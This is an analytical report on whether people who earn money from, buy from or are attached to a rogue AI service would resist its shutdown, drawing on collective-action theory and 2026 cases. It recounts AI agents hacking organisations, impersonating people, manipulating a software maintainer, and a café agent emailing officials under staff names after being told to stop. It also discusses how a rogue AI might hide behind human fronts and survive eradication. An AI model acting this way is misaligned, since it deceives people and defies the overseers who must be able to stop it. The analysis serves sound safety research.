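# Would People Who Benefit from Rogue AI Services Resist Their Shutdown?

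## What is a rogue AI service, and who would gain from it?

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of any person or organisation. A rogue AI service is paid work, a product or a tool that such a system supplies to people, either openly or behind a human front, such as a company whose registered owner only passes on the AI's instructions. People who gain money, a service or companionship from a rogue AI are its beneficiaries, whether or not they know that they are dealing with one. Some of them might object if a government tried to remove it. Those who act politically to protect it form a constituency, which could slow the removal of a dangerous system or push officials to accept less than full removal.

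Nobody has documented a rogue AI with human defenders, so any answer about whether people would resist its shutdown relies on comparison with other services that authorities closed, or tried to close, while people were still using them. These include file-sharing sites, darknet markets (hidden online markets, largely for illegal goods), popular apps, and schemes that paid their members. The comparison is limited because people ran all of those services, so there was somebody to arrest, sue or bargain with, at least in principle.

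### Rogue AI, containment and eradication

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 synthesis of the evidence on general-purpose AI, defines loss of control as one or more AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control" when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Here, an AI only has to meet the first part of that definition to count as rogue. An agent that runs outside anyone's control for an afternoon is rogue for that time, even if its developer then stops it easily.

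People who benefit from a rogue AI could make it harder to regain control. Regaining control involves engineering work and damage to networks, and officials who act could also lose votes, support, cooperation or legal authority. A system that is technically easy to switch off could still be politically hard to switch off if enough people wanted to keep it running. The Report concentrates on "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, and distinguishes it from "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that their control weakens. A rogue AI that many people wanted to keep would combine the two.

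Other documents draw the boundary differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both active and passive cases under one definition, and adds that people might release highly autonomous systems on purpose. A system released that way would probably have at least one human supporter from the start. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, reserves "rogue AI" for the worst case, a sophisticated, power-seeking system that is deeply entrenched and resists human control, and calls a weaker system that resists shutdown a "nuisance rogue". The wider sense suits this question better because even a fairly modest system could have paying customers. Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), objects to the word altogether as an anthropomorphism that obscures the real issues. The objection is fair where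 "rogue" suggests rebellion or malice, but this report uses the word only to mean that nobody controls the system.

Containment means stopping a rogue AI from operating freely or spreading, even if copies survive. Eradication means removing every working or recoverable copy. Gruetzemacher's emergency plan makes a similar distinction. Its containment stage cuts the AI off from the infrastructure it runs on, by measures ranging from isolating a single data centre to shutting down power supplies, and the AI may survive this stage in a confined state. A second stage, "threat neutralization", must come before the authorities lift those measures, or a surviving copy could start the emergency again. This stage could be very hard. Gruetzemacher gives the example of an AI that has split its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) across many consumer devices and reassembles itself once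 the emergency eases.

Containment might interrupt a service for a week, which its beneficiaries may be willing to wait out, but eradication ends the service permanently and may require access to copies on their own machines.

### Neither a product nor a criminal's tool

A workable test for whether an AI is rogue is whether anyone's decision would stop it. If a company's chatbot misbehaves, the company can withdraw it, and a court or regulator can order the company to do so. Users who dislike the decision can complain to someone with the power to reverse it. A criminal's AI tool also depends on a person. If a fraudster uses an AI to write scam messages, arresting the fraudster usually leaves the tool with no operator and no purpose. A rogue AI has neither an owner who could be ordered to withdraw it nor an operator who could be arrested.

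The test leaves some awkward cases. The Report notes that someone might deliberately design or instruct an AI to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe less human control would be good. The system remains a tool as long as that person can still call it back, and becomes rogue once they cannot. Human fronts are another awkward case, because a front may sign the lease, hold the bank account and pay the staff, making the service look like an ordinary small business to outsiders. Closing the business would remove one of the AI's channels but leave the AI running.

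### The incidents of 2026

During 2026 several developers disclosed that their AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, had acted outside their intended limits. The best-known case is an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and that a joint disclosure with OpenAI on 21 July attributed it to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, lists further disclosures up to 9 October. Anthropic reported that its models had hacked three organisations, Meta reported one such hack, and Google confirmed three by its Gemini model. Australia's prime minister said that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a health statistics portal, and an Anthropic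 model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Moody describes two more cases, in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki as a message board, and an agent under test at the UK's AI Security Institute invented human identities to get malicious code into a public software project. None of these accounts mentions anyone who earned money from the agents, used a service they provided or felt attached to them. The people mentioned are targets or bystanders, such as the wiki administrator whom the agents impersonated. The person who came closest to helping an agent was the software maintainer who approved the code from the AI Security Institute's agent, but the agent manipulated the maintainer into doing so rather than offering any benefit.

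The accounts also don't describe a system that kept itself running for months beyond its developer's reach, as a business with regular staff or customers would need to. In February, the Report judged that AI agents could not yet sustain the long autonomous operation that loss of control would require. The incidents that followed in the summer make that judgement look less secure, but an October review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), still found only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios. It recommended that governments keep monitoring the capabilities that could lead to them. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the laboratories quickly locked down their systems after the summer but that the ability to detect loss of control has lagged behind. If so, a rogue AI service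 might find its first customers before anyone recognised that it was rogue.

### Five kinds of beneficiary

*Paid workers* do tasks for the AI for wages or fees, perhaps through a marketplace where software agents hire people. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) imagine the staff of AI-run firms, who spend most of their time following instructions that robots could carry out if the law allowed it. The firms flourish, but the staff feel disempowered and demoralised. A wage gives people a reason to want their employer to survive, but it doesn't necessarily make them loyal. The same scenario includes an employee who hands over an AI system's source code for a bag of cash, partly out of fear of the robot that delivers it. A single bribe like this makes the employee an accomplice with something to hide, but it doesn't give them a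 continuing income to protect.

*Customers* buy something from the AI that is cheaper or better than they could get elsewhere. If the AI is eradicated, they lose the difference between its offer and the next best one. For example, if a rogue AI translates a document for £2 and its nearest competitor charges £10, customers can still get translations after the eradication, but they pay £8 more per document. Customers could be the largest group, with the least to lose per person.

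*Businesses that build on its tools* would be fewer than its customers, but each would have more at stake, and some would already employ lawyers. A firm whose software calls on the AI for every order would have to rewrite that software after a shutdown, and might lose customers of its own in the meantime. Such a firm is dependent in the full sense, which means relying on a service for income or for a task that would be costly to do another way.

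*Holders of assets tied to the AI* might own a digital token whose price follows the AI's earnings, own shares in a front company, or be owed money by one. They may never have used the service. They cannot switch to a rival, because eradicating the AI would destroy what they own. Even a rumour of eradication could lower the price of their assets.

*People attached to the AI* have an emotional bond with that particular system, apart from its practical use, so an equally good replacement would not satisfy them. The Report mentions that, as emotional attachments to AI systems grow stronger, some people may try to remove restrictions on those systems for ethical reasons, but it finds significant uncertainty about how common such motives are and whether people who have them could act on them.

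One person can belong to several of these groups, and what people know about the source of their gain matters as much as which group they are in. A bookkeeper at a front company may sincerely defend it as an ordinary employer, then stop after learning that it is a front for an AI. Someone attached to the AI as an AI already knows they are dealing with one, so the same news would not change their position.

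### From benefit to resistance

The claim that beneficiaries would protect a rogue AI has five links, and any of them can fail.

1. **The AI supplies something that people value.** It may not. A system that gains more from staying hidden has little reason to take on customers, and one that does offer services may do so badly.
2. **People come to rely on it.** If lawful services are nearly as good and nearly as cheap, users will have lost little by the time anyone removes it.
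3. **They learn that it may be removed.** Officials may act quickly or in secret, and people who do not know that a rogue AI is behind the service may not connect a warning about one with themselves.
4. **They organise.** They may prefer to move quietly to a similar service, or wait for others to do the campaigning. Some will be ashamed or afraid to defend a rogue AI in public.
5. **Officials delay or narrow their action.** They may go ahead regardless, particularly if the danger is plain and the defenders are few.

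All five links have to hold, so the whole chain is less likely to hold than any one of them. If, for illustration, each link had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, all five would hold about 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At 50% each, the figure would be about 3%. Nobody has measured the real probabilities, and they would vary together, because people are more likely to rely on and fight for a service they value highly.

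Dependence on the service can also deter a shutdown without the fourth link, because officials who expect a shutdown to hurt people may hold back before anyone has organised. In that case, there may be no protest to observe.

### Earlier versions of the argument

Writers on AI safety have made parts of this argument before, mostly in passing. The fullest account of the incentive is in *Can’t we just unplug it?*, a forum essay that grew out of a discussion at Britain's foreign ministry. It lists six properties that make a system hard to switch off. One is dependence, and the examples include large banks, telecoms and energy production. Removing a system that people depend on damages other things they value, which makes removal less desirable in itself. The damage also falls on particular people, who might lose a livelihood or only a comfort, and each of them has some incentive to resist the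 removal. The essay then asks who the "we" in "can't we just unplug it?" is supposed to be. It speculates that people's feelings might create as much pressure against unplugging as their finances would, because some users would depend on an AI emotionally and others would worry about its welfare. It treats the worry about welfare as misplaced, but concedes that nobody knows. One reader replied with a stronger prediction, that pulling the plug would become unthinkable even if everyone professed to see a 1% chance of extinction.

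All of this is reasoning from analogy, and it concerns the second link and the start of the fourth. People who have an incentive to resist a shutdown may not act on it. The essay also leaves out investors, who may have the clearest incentive of anyone.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a similar point about the institution that would have to shut the system down. They argue that an off switch works if people can identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and stop those components without creating a greater hazard. The last condition is harder to meet when finance, logistics or medicine relies on the system. An organisation may keep its legal authority and physical access but still find intervention increasingly difficult because it has no workable alternative. They treat the capacity to intervene as a function of six factors: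 how well people can locate the process, observe it and isolate it, whether anyone has effective authority to act, how far important functions depend on the system, and how much independent fallback capacity exists. They assign no values to these factors, so the function is more a checklist than a measurement. They also say this outcome is not inevitable, since fallback systems, retained human expertise and rehearsed transitions all make stopping the system less disruptive.

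The dependence they describe is on AI that institutions adopted openly. A hospital that relies on a licensed system, for example, acquired it through procurement. A rogue AI would have to become that important without anyone's approval, or hide behind a supplier that had been approved. The argument therefore applies best to a rogue AI operating behind a human front, and rather poorly to one that trades under its own name.

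Some people might knowingly help a dangerous AI. People on AI safety forums have called them traitors or quislings, and have divided them into those who share the AI's goals and those who care about the AI itself, whatever its goals. The second group overlaps with the attached beneficiaries described above. Nobody in those discussions has a good estimate of how many people would do this.

In one of Critch and Tsimerman's fictional scenarios, two AI systems announce that they have taken control of the internet and many of the world's robots. More than a few percent of humanity, but less than half, accepts them as its new government. These supporters include employees of the company that built some of the robots, who know what the technology can do. War follows, the side with the AI systems wins, and the systems later kill the surviving humans, including their former allies. Critch and Tsimerman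 present this as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast, and they don't base the share of supporters on a survey or precedent. The supporters also differ from people who benefit from a rogue AI service, because most want to be on the winning side and few are protecting a wage or a cheap service. They choose sides after the AI systems have seized power, whereas beneficiaries would matter earlier, while a government could still act and had to decide whether acting was worth the trouble.

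## How could a rogue AI come to pay or serve people?

A rogue AI would probably start with very little to offer people. Xu (2026) writes in *The Agent Economy* that software agents today cannot own assets, enter binding agreements or receive payments directly, so a human intermediary holds the legal identity, the bank account or the cryptographic keys. An agent that works for a company uses the company's identity, accounts and keys. A rogue AI has no such sponsor, so it would have to find people willing to provide these things or operate without them.

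### Why an AI might need people

The most obvious reason for a rogue AI to pay people is to get physical work done, such as carrying a parcel upstairs. Fortune (2026) describes AI agents that run shops and cafés with no human "decision-makers" but hire people for tasks the agents can't do themselves. A rogue AI might also need people to open accounts or sign leases, since banks ask for identity documents and landlords want a signature. Hosting costs money too, and if the AI relies on a commercial model for its reasoning, somebody has to keep paying for that model, even if the AI's own files are tiny.

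A human name also helps with officials. Mona, an AI agent managing a café in Stockholm, emailed the alcohol licensing department under the names of human employees because it reasoned that officials would reply faster to a person. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, it did so again under another colleague's name after being told to stop.

Cryptocurrency could remove some of these needs. Any person or program can create a wallet by generating a pair of keys, without showing identification. Xu proposes that AI agents use such wallets to sell services and buy computing with the proceeds, so that they can support themselves without human funding. The economy Xu describes mostly doesn't exist yet, and an AI with a wallet would still need a person to sign a lease or meet a delivery driver.

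A rogue AI could also make money through crime, but victims complain, as Hugging Face did in July. Selling a lawful service, such as translation, would attract less attention. A customer who gets a decent translation at a good price has nothing to report, and the agent would look like any other web application to its hosting company. But businesses also face taxes, licences and identity checks. A rogue AI could hardly pass an identity check honestly, so it would probably have to set up its business unlawfully, and it could be discovered if someone asked who owned the account.

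### RentAHuman

RentAHuman, which the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched on 1 February 2026, is the nearest thing to a labour market where software does the hiring. Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, explains that a developer connects an AI agent to the site, and the agent searches profiles by location, skill and hourly rate. It can message somebody directly or post a task, called a bounty. The site holds the payment in escrow until the worker sends proof, such as a geo-tagged photograph. Early offers included $100 to hold up a sign saying that an AI had paid for it, and $5 for photos that an AI might find "fascinating or confusing". The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* judged that the site was probably a gimmick.

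People signed up far faster than work appeared. By 11 March there were more than 590,000 registered workers and 11,300 active bounties. Tani put the number of completed jobs at more than 5,500, which is less than one for every hundred registered workers. Even the bounty figure may make the site look busier than it was. When Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected every public listing on 20 February, they found only 303. The homepage advertised 12,049 bounties at the time, which matched the total number of workers those listings sought, since a single listing might ask for 500 people to follow a social media account.

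The median listing in their sample offered $25 per worker. Requesters had filled almost none of the places. One table in the paper gives a fill rate of 0.8%, but the paper's count of 295 filled places works out at about 2.4%. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no worker hired. One of the researchers tried a small job, which was to follow an Instagram page and send a screenshot as proof, but never received an acceptance or a payment.

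WIRED reporter Reece Rogers did no better, earning nothing in two days on RentAHuman, according to his account in Ars Technica, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that no agent contacted him even after he cut his rate to $5 an hour, so he began applying for work. He got no reply about a $10 job listening to a podcast and tweeting about it. An agent called Adi then offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic for an AI start-up, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. A third job, putting up flyers, also earned him nothing. The work was advertising for AI companies, and Rogers found that human founders were micromanaging the supposedly autonomous agents.

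Later evidence also points to people as the main source of demand. YeckehZaare's *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026) examined 981 listings on 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Requesters had cancelled 531. Of the 779 that advertised an actual task, only 72 were labelled as requested by an agent or bot, and those came from 20 display names. Two rival sites were nearly empty. Three-quarters of the agent-labelled tasks involved physical action, compared with 45% of those labelled human, which is roughly what one would expect if software hires people to do what it can't. YeckehZaare doesn't treat the difference as confirmed, because the data come from so few accounts. The labels are also poor evidence of who was in charge, since users or the platform supply them and nobody verifies them.

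The company has since moved towards more ordinary work. *RentAHuman*, a page by its investor Y Combinator, lists data collection for AI and robotics companies, such as recordings of household chores, and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, the site's homepage in December 2026, also offers sign campaigns, design comparisons and user testing. The homepage advertises more than 787,000 profiles but gives no total for completed jobs. The site had 776,000 sign-ups in July, so growth has become very slow.

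Liteplo claims the site reached $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks. Requesters pay a cut of each job but no subscription, while workers can pay $9.99 a month for a verified account. If the recurring revenue came from those subscriptions, about 2,000 workers were paying it and very little came from agents.

RentAHuman shows that many people will at least consider taking orders and money from software, but not that they would be loyal to a rogue AI. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* points out that the site's agents act for human account holders, usually a company or developer. Payments run through ordinary cards and bank transfers. If one agent vanished, its owner could connect another. Most registered users have never earned anything from the site, so they would lose very little if it closed. Signing up is free, and many of them were probably just curious.

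### Agents that run businesses

A rogue AI that paid people regularly would have to run something like a business. The best-documented attempts to have AI run businesses come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that gives AI agents real businesses to manage and studies what goes wrong. It signed a three-year lease on a shop and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to make a profit, as Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. By August the shop, Andon Market, had made sales but no profit.

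Mona's café has done worse: Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that a screen on its wall showed a starting stake of 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) down 93.8% to 18,486 in under three months. An earlier Associated Press report, carried in Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, gave a budget of just over $21,000, with less than $5,000 left and sales of about $5,700 since mid-April. Much of the money had gone on one-off set-up costs, so the 93.8% fall overstates the café's day-to-day losses. Still, neither business was close to supporting itself, let alone paying for its own computing and having money left over.

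Both also relied on people for much more than making coffee. Andon Labs' staff signed the shop's lease and helped with permits, and SFist (2026) reports that the agent, Luna, sometimes struggled with the permits. Luna also needed supervision to dismiss a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and it recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs' staff told it to look up its own rules. People then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had hired three employees by that point, according to Pirate Wires.

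None of those employees depends on the AI in the way a rogue AI's workers would. Andon Labs formally employs them all on guaranteed pay so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. If the lab replaced Luna, they would still have their contracts. The shop is therefore decent evidence that an AI can recruit and direct staff, but it doesn't show whether they would defend it.

The shop's poor finances are a weaker guide to the future, because it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have overtaken, and because retail is a hard business. A rogue AI would more likely sell software, writing or some other digital service than open a café, since it would need no premises and could serve customers at any hour. But it would lack the lease, bank account and patient owner that Luna had from the start.

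Some developers have tried to make agents cover their own running costs through gig work, prediction markets and the sale of crypto tokens. Many of these attempts have failed, and it is hard to tell real successes from marketing, partly because people also sell advice on how to make money with agents. Tokens can create beneficiaries even if the agent provides no useful service. A token's price depends on what the next buyer will pay, so it can rise while the agent earns nothing. A few thousand people could then have money invested in the token of an agent that has no employees or customers, much like investors in a Ponzi scheme. Their stake would also be fragile, because tokens are easy to issue and the agent, or whoever promotes it, could abandon one and launch another.

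### Illustration: 200 people on the payroll

Suppose a rogue AI earns $100,000 a month, spends $60,000 on computing, and pays the other $40,000 to 200 people, or $200 each. These numbers are invented and generous by the standards of 2026, since the revenue is five times what RentAHuman claimed to be collecting soon after its launch.

A full-time job is about 173 hours a month, which pays $1,257 at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour and $3,467 at $20 an hour. The $200 each person earns is about 16% of the minimum-wage total and less than 6% of the total at $20 an hour. They could make the same amount from ten hours of work at $20 an hour, or from eight typical RentAHuman tasks if somebody actually paid for them.

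Most Americans who lost that money would be annoyed, and a few would miss a bill payment. Hardly any would have to change how they live, and most could make up the difference with a few extra shifts. But in a country where a full-time job pays $300 a month, $200 is a serious income. The JURIST commentary says a site like RentAHuman could be an extraordinary opportunity for people with few other ways to earn foreign money, but that these people are often the least able to collect because the payment system shuts them out. Its author tried to join from Iran and learned during registration that bounties weren't available there.

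An equal split is also unlikely. Suppose ten of the 200 people handle the accounts, the premises and the difficult phone calls, and get $2,000 a month each. The other 190 share the remaining $20,000, or about $105 each. The ten would really feel the loss of income, and they also know the most about the business. Alternatively, the AI could spend the whole $40,000 on full-time staff at $20 an hour, but it could only afford eleven of them. With a fixed budget, the more people the AI pays, the less each would lose on average if the payments stopped.

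Most of the people who gain are also not on the payroll. The computing suppliers receive $60,000 a month, more than all the workers together, but that is a small account for a large hosting company. If the $100,000 a month comes from 2,000 customers who each pay $50 for something that would cost them $70 elsewhere, the customers save $40,000 a month between them. That is as much as the whole payroll, but it is only $20 per person, and probably few people would go to a protest over that amount.

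Each worker stands to lose only the difference between what they gain from this work and what they would gain from doing something else, which may be much less than $200. RentAHuman had roughly fifty registered workers for every bounty in March. With that many people competing, a requester needs to pay only the minimum somebody will accept, and a worker who receives that minimum loses almost nothing when the job disappears.

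### Open and concealed supply

A rogue AI could sell its services openly as an AI or have a person act as the seller. Selling openly has some appeal. Customers enjoyed the novelty of Mona's café, and Felix Johnson, one of Luna's recruits, told reporters that he had been wary of AI job scams but left his interview "quite impressed", according to Moneywise. But novelty wears off, and *On Running a Real Business*, a post published in Luna's name after 13 days of trading, observes that customers who first come out of curiosity will return only if the quality is good.

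These customers and workers also knew, or could find out, that a company was responsible for the AI. With a rogue AI, a customer with a complaint would have no one to sue, and a bank or hosting company that learned what it was dealing with would have good reason to close the account. An openly rogue AI would therefore be pushed towards digital services, cryptocurrency and suppliers who don't ask questions, and towards customers who are comfortable with all three. Its users would at least know what they could lose when a government announced that it was going after the AI.

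A rogue AI with a human front could pass for an ordinary firm and reach almost anyone. The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined something similar in 1986. According to the JURIST commentary, his "personless corporation" gradually replaces its workers with machines, hands its decisions to computers and buys back its own shares, and outsiders would hardly notice the change.

Concealing an AI may not take much effort. In February, RentAHuman labelled 300 of its 303 listings as coming from a human, including all 99 that had arrived through channels built for software. Some of those 99 may well have come from people using software tools, so the labels weren't necessarily false. Mehta and Deshkumar conclude that workers had no reliable way to tell whether a person, an agent or an automated pipeline was hiring them. SFist reports that Luna did not tell its first two hires at the interview stage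 that their only boss would be an AI, even though its owners were keen to publicise the experiment.

An AI that conceals itself depends on a human front. A person who controls the bank account can empty it, demand a bigger share or go to the police, and an AI with no legal standing can't take them to court. The authorities can also arrest the front, a weakness an openly rogue AI would not have. A concealed service could grow larger and last longer before anyone noticed it, but it could lose its income within hours if one person was caught or had a change of heart. Using several fronts would reduce that risk but increase the number of people who might talk.

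If the AI concealed its role, a government would also have to convince staff and customers that an AI was running the firm before they had any reason to stop defending it. An open service would attract fewer people, but they would already know an AI was running it, so a government couldn't weaken their support by revealing that.

### Would it share anything?

A rogue AI could pay wages even if it had no surplus to share. In the illustration, the AI has nothing left at the end of the month, but 200 people still get paid because it needs them to do things it can't do. It probably wouldn't give money away, because an AI trying to grow would do better to spend every spare dollar on computing. As AI systems and robots improve, fewer tasks will require a person, and a rogue AI would have no reason to keep paying people it no longer needed.

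Theft and deception are a more serious alternative, and the agents in the incidents of 2026 did both. On RentAHuman, some requesters seem to get work for free by letting applicants do the task as part of their application and then never hiring them. Mehta and Deshkumar call this "engage-then-ghost", though they confirmed it in only one test of their own. They also found listings seeking bulk email accounts or someone to impersonate a software engineer in job interviews. Simple screening rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, and the researchers had judged 51 of those 52 abusive. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes staff checking almost every customer interaction with its AI-run vending machines by hand, partly because they worried about scams against customers.

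Cheating works best on people the AI will never need again. Someone cheated out of payment for following an Instagram page can be replaced by any of hundreds of thousands of other applicants. A landlord, a bookkeeper or the person whose name is on the bank account is much harder to replace and could do serious damage if cheated. A calculating rogue AI would therefore have reason to pay a small number of people well and on time, pay a larger number as little as possible, and steal when it could avoid attracting attention. That would leave it with a few beneficiaries who had a lot to lose, many people with little reason to care what happened to it, and some with a grudge.

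## When do people who gain from a service organise to defend it?

A service with millions of users can close without a protest. To defend it, someone has to write letters, pay lawyers and attend meetings, and users who do none of this benefit just as much if the campaign succeeds. Whether users band together to defend a service therefore depends on how much each of them would lose and how easily they can organise.

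### Olson on collective action

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard account of this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A service's survival is what economists call a collective good, because all its users gain from it, including those who did nothing to save it. In a large group, one person's help makes too little difference to justify the time or money it takes, so self-interested members leave the work to others, even though they would all be better off if everyone helped.

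Small groups organise more easily than large ones because each member has a larger share of the gain, everyone can see who isn't contributing, and one member may have enough at stake to pay for the whole campaign. Large groups can still organise if they offer something that only contributors receive, such as the insurance some trade unions provide to members. Olson called these rewards (and the corresponding penalties) selective incentives.

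Economists often credit Olson with the related idea that lobbying succeeds when it brings large benefits to a few people at a small cost to everyone else. Giberson's *Concentrated Benefits and Dispersed Costs* notes that political scientists trace the idea to E. E. Schattschneider's 1935 book on the Smoot-Hawley tariff. US sugar subsidies are a more recent example. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a Princeton teaching chapter on interest groups, explains that they raise the price of sugar slightly for each consumer and bring a fortune to a handful of growers, who fight hard to keep them.

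### Wilson's four types of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their benefits and costs fall heavily on a few people or lightly on many.

- **Client politics:** a few people gain and many pay a little, as with the sugar subsidies.
- **Entrepreneurial politics:** many people gain a little and a few pay a lot, as when a legislature closes a tax loophole. The name refers to the political entrepreneur who usually has to organise the public before anything happens.
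- **Interest group politics:** a few people gain, a few others pay, and both sides organise. Unions and employers fight over workplace safety in this way.
- **Majoritarian politics:** both the gains and the costs are spread widely. Defending the Earth against asteroids would protect everyone, but hardly anyone campaigns for or against it.

The policy here is eradicating a rogue AI. This would mainly benefit the public as a whole, by protecting people from harm, so the type of politics depends mostly on who would lose from it.

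| Beneficiary | What eradication would cost each of them | Likely type of politics |
|---|---|---|
| Paid workers | A living for a few, pocket money for most | Entrepreneurial for full-time staff, majoritarian for occasional workers |
| Customers | The difference between the AI's price and the next best | Majoritarian |
| Businesses that build on its tools | Months of rebuilding and perhaps lost customers | Entrepreneurial |
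| Holders of assets tied to the AI | Up to everything they put in | Entrepreneurial if a few people hold most of the assets |
| People attached to the AI | A loss that no replacement makes good | Entrepreneurial, though the cost isn't financial |

If some of those who gain from eradication also have a lot at stake, the result is interest group politics. A translation agency losing clients to a rogue AI, or a company whose network the AI has broken into, has as strong a motive to organise as the AI's staff. The AI's defenders might then describe the eradication as client politics, a favour to established firms that can't compete.

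*Assessing the Lay of the Land* criticises Wilson's test on the grounds that politics itself shapes who gains and who loses. It instead sorts issues by whether each side has organised. The criticism is especially relevant to a rogue AI, which would set its own payroll and could pay fewer people more, creating a group with a lot to lose. The chapter also points out that some groups can hardly organise, such as future victims of gun violence, who don't yet know they will be victims. The same would be true of a rogue AI's future victims. A disaster can suddenly draw public attention to a danger, but organised opponents of action usually respond by calling for more study until the attention fades.

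Wilson's scheme mainly describes how laws and regulations are made, where opponents have an advantage because passing anything is difficult. But a security agency that already has the power to shut down a rogue AI doesn't need a new law. People who benefit from the AI would have to stop an operation already under way, which is harder than blocking a bill.

### 10,000 workers and 100 million other people

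Suppose that eradicating a rogue AI would cost 10,000 workers $5,000 a year each and would spare 100 million people an expected loss of $2 a year each. An expected loss is a loss multiplied by its probability, so $2 could mean a one in 10,000 chance of losing $20,000. On these invented figures, the public would avoid a total expected loss of $200 million a year, four times the $50 million the workers would lose.

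But each worker has 2,500 times as much at stake as each member of the public. If writing to a politician takes an hour, and people value an hour at $20, the letter takes $20 worth of time. That is ten times what a member of the public could gain in a year, even if the letter were certain to succeed. A worker would break even if the letter raised their chance of keeping a year's income by 0.4 percentage points ($20 ÷ $5,000).

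One letter in 10,000 probably wouldn't make much difference, so Olson's theory predicts that many of the workers would do nothing too. But they could afford an organisation. If each gave $100, or 2% of a year's loss, they would have $1 million for lawyers and advertising. The public could match that with one cent each, but collecting a cent from 100 million people would cost far more than it raised.

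Organised minorities sometimes defeat large majorities. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* cites polls in which about 80% of both Democrats and Republicans supported stronger background checks at gun shows, a measure that Congress had rejected several times. The chapter attributes these defeats to the National Rifle Association, which has a mass membership, money from gun manufacturers and experienced leaders. Ten thousand people who work online for a rogue AI would start with none of these, and they may live in dozens of countries.

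The example also makes the public look more helpless than it is. People already pay governments to protect them from dangers they wouldn't organise against on their own, and politicians may act because they expect voters to blame them for a disaster. A small chance of catastrophe may also frighten people much more than the $2 figure suggests.

### How a benefit creates its own defenders

The calculation treats a dollar lost and a dollar gained as equally important, but people usually care more about the loss. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this loss aversion, and estimated in 1992 that losses weigh about 2.25 times as much as gains of the same size. In an experiment by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, people who had just received a coffee mug wanted about $7 to sell it, while people without one would pay about $3. Estimates vary with the stakes and the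 people involved. At a ratio of 2.25, losing $5,000 a year would matter to a worker about as much as gaining $11,250.

Loss aversion would make a shutdown harder the longer the service had been running. Someone a rogue AI has paid every month for two years may have taken on a higher rent and would see the end of the payments as a pay cut, while someone it offered work last week would only lose an opportunity. A shutdown would also spare the public its $2 loss, but most people would never notice.

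Over time, a benefit can change politics by creating a group that depends on it. Political scientists call this policy feedback. Social Security, the US public pension, is the standard example. According to *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, neither its supporters nor its opponents were especially well organised when Congress created it in 1935. Today retired people are among the best-organised groups in American politics, and proposals to cut their pensions rarely get far. Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) attributes part of this change to the programme itself, which gave older people a shared interest to protect, as well as the income and free time to take part in politics.

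People who benefit from a service don't always defend it. In 1988 Congress expanded coverage for catastrophic illness under Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, and funded it partly by charging wealthier pensioners more. The people who had to pay opposed the law so fiercely that Congress repealed it.

A rogue AI would probably produce weaker policy feedback than a state pension does. Pensioners have a legal right to their money, believe they have earned it, and have had decades to organise. A rogue AI's workers might be paid through a changing series of accounts and not know how many others there are. Policy feedback is therefore a much stronger reason to worry about a rogue AI that has operated for years than about one that has operated for weeks.

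### Customers as allies

In Olson's theory, customers who each save a few dollars have little political weight. Culpepper and Thelen (2020), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, argue that customers can protect a company without organising. So many people use companies such as Amazon, Google and Uber in their daily lives that politicians hesitate to interfere, because they expect voters to blame them for the inconvenience. Culpepper and Thelen call this platform power. It can work before anyone has complained, and it doesn't depend on lobbying or threats to move jobs elsewhere.

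Platform power requires both dependence and goodwill. Lego lacks it because customers can live without the toys, even though they like them. People depend on their electricity supplier but don't love it, and they want the government to regulate it because it could overcharge them. A business that relied on a rogue AI for every order might feel the same way, and might ask the government to take over the system and keep it running rather than leave it alone.

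The alliance also weakens when people start to think as citizens instead of consumers. In the United States, Uber presented itself as a champion of choice against inefficient taxi monopolies. In Denmark, taxi companies and unions focused the argument on tax evasion by drivers and its effect on the welfare state. A union commissioned comic videos about a man called Poul Uberman, whose colleagues and mother-in-law explain how untaxed rides affect public services. The videos received over 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people, and Uber lost the political fight. A government could probably make a similar case against a rogue AI more easily, since hacking and danger to the public are more alarming than unpaid tax.

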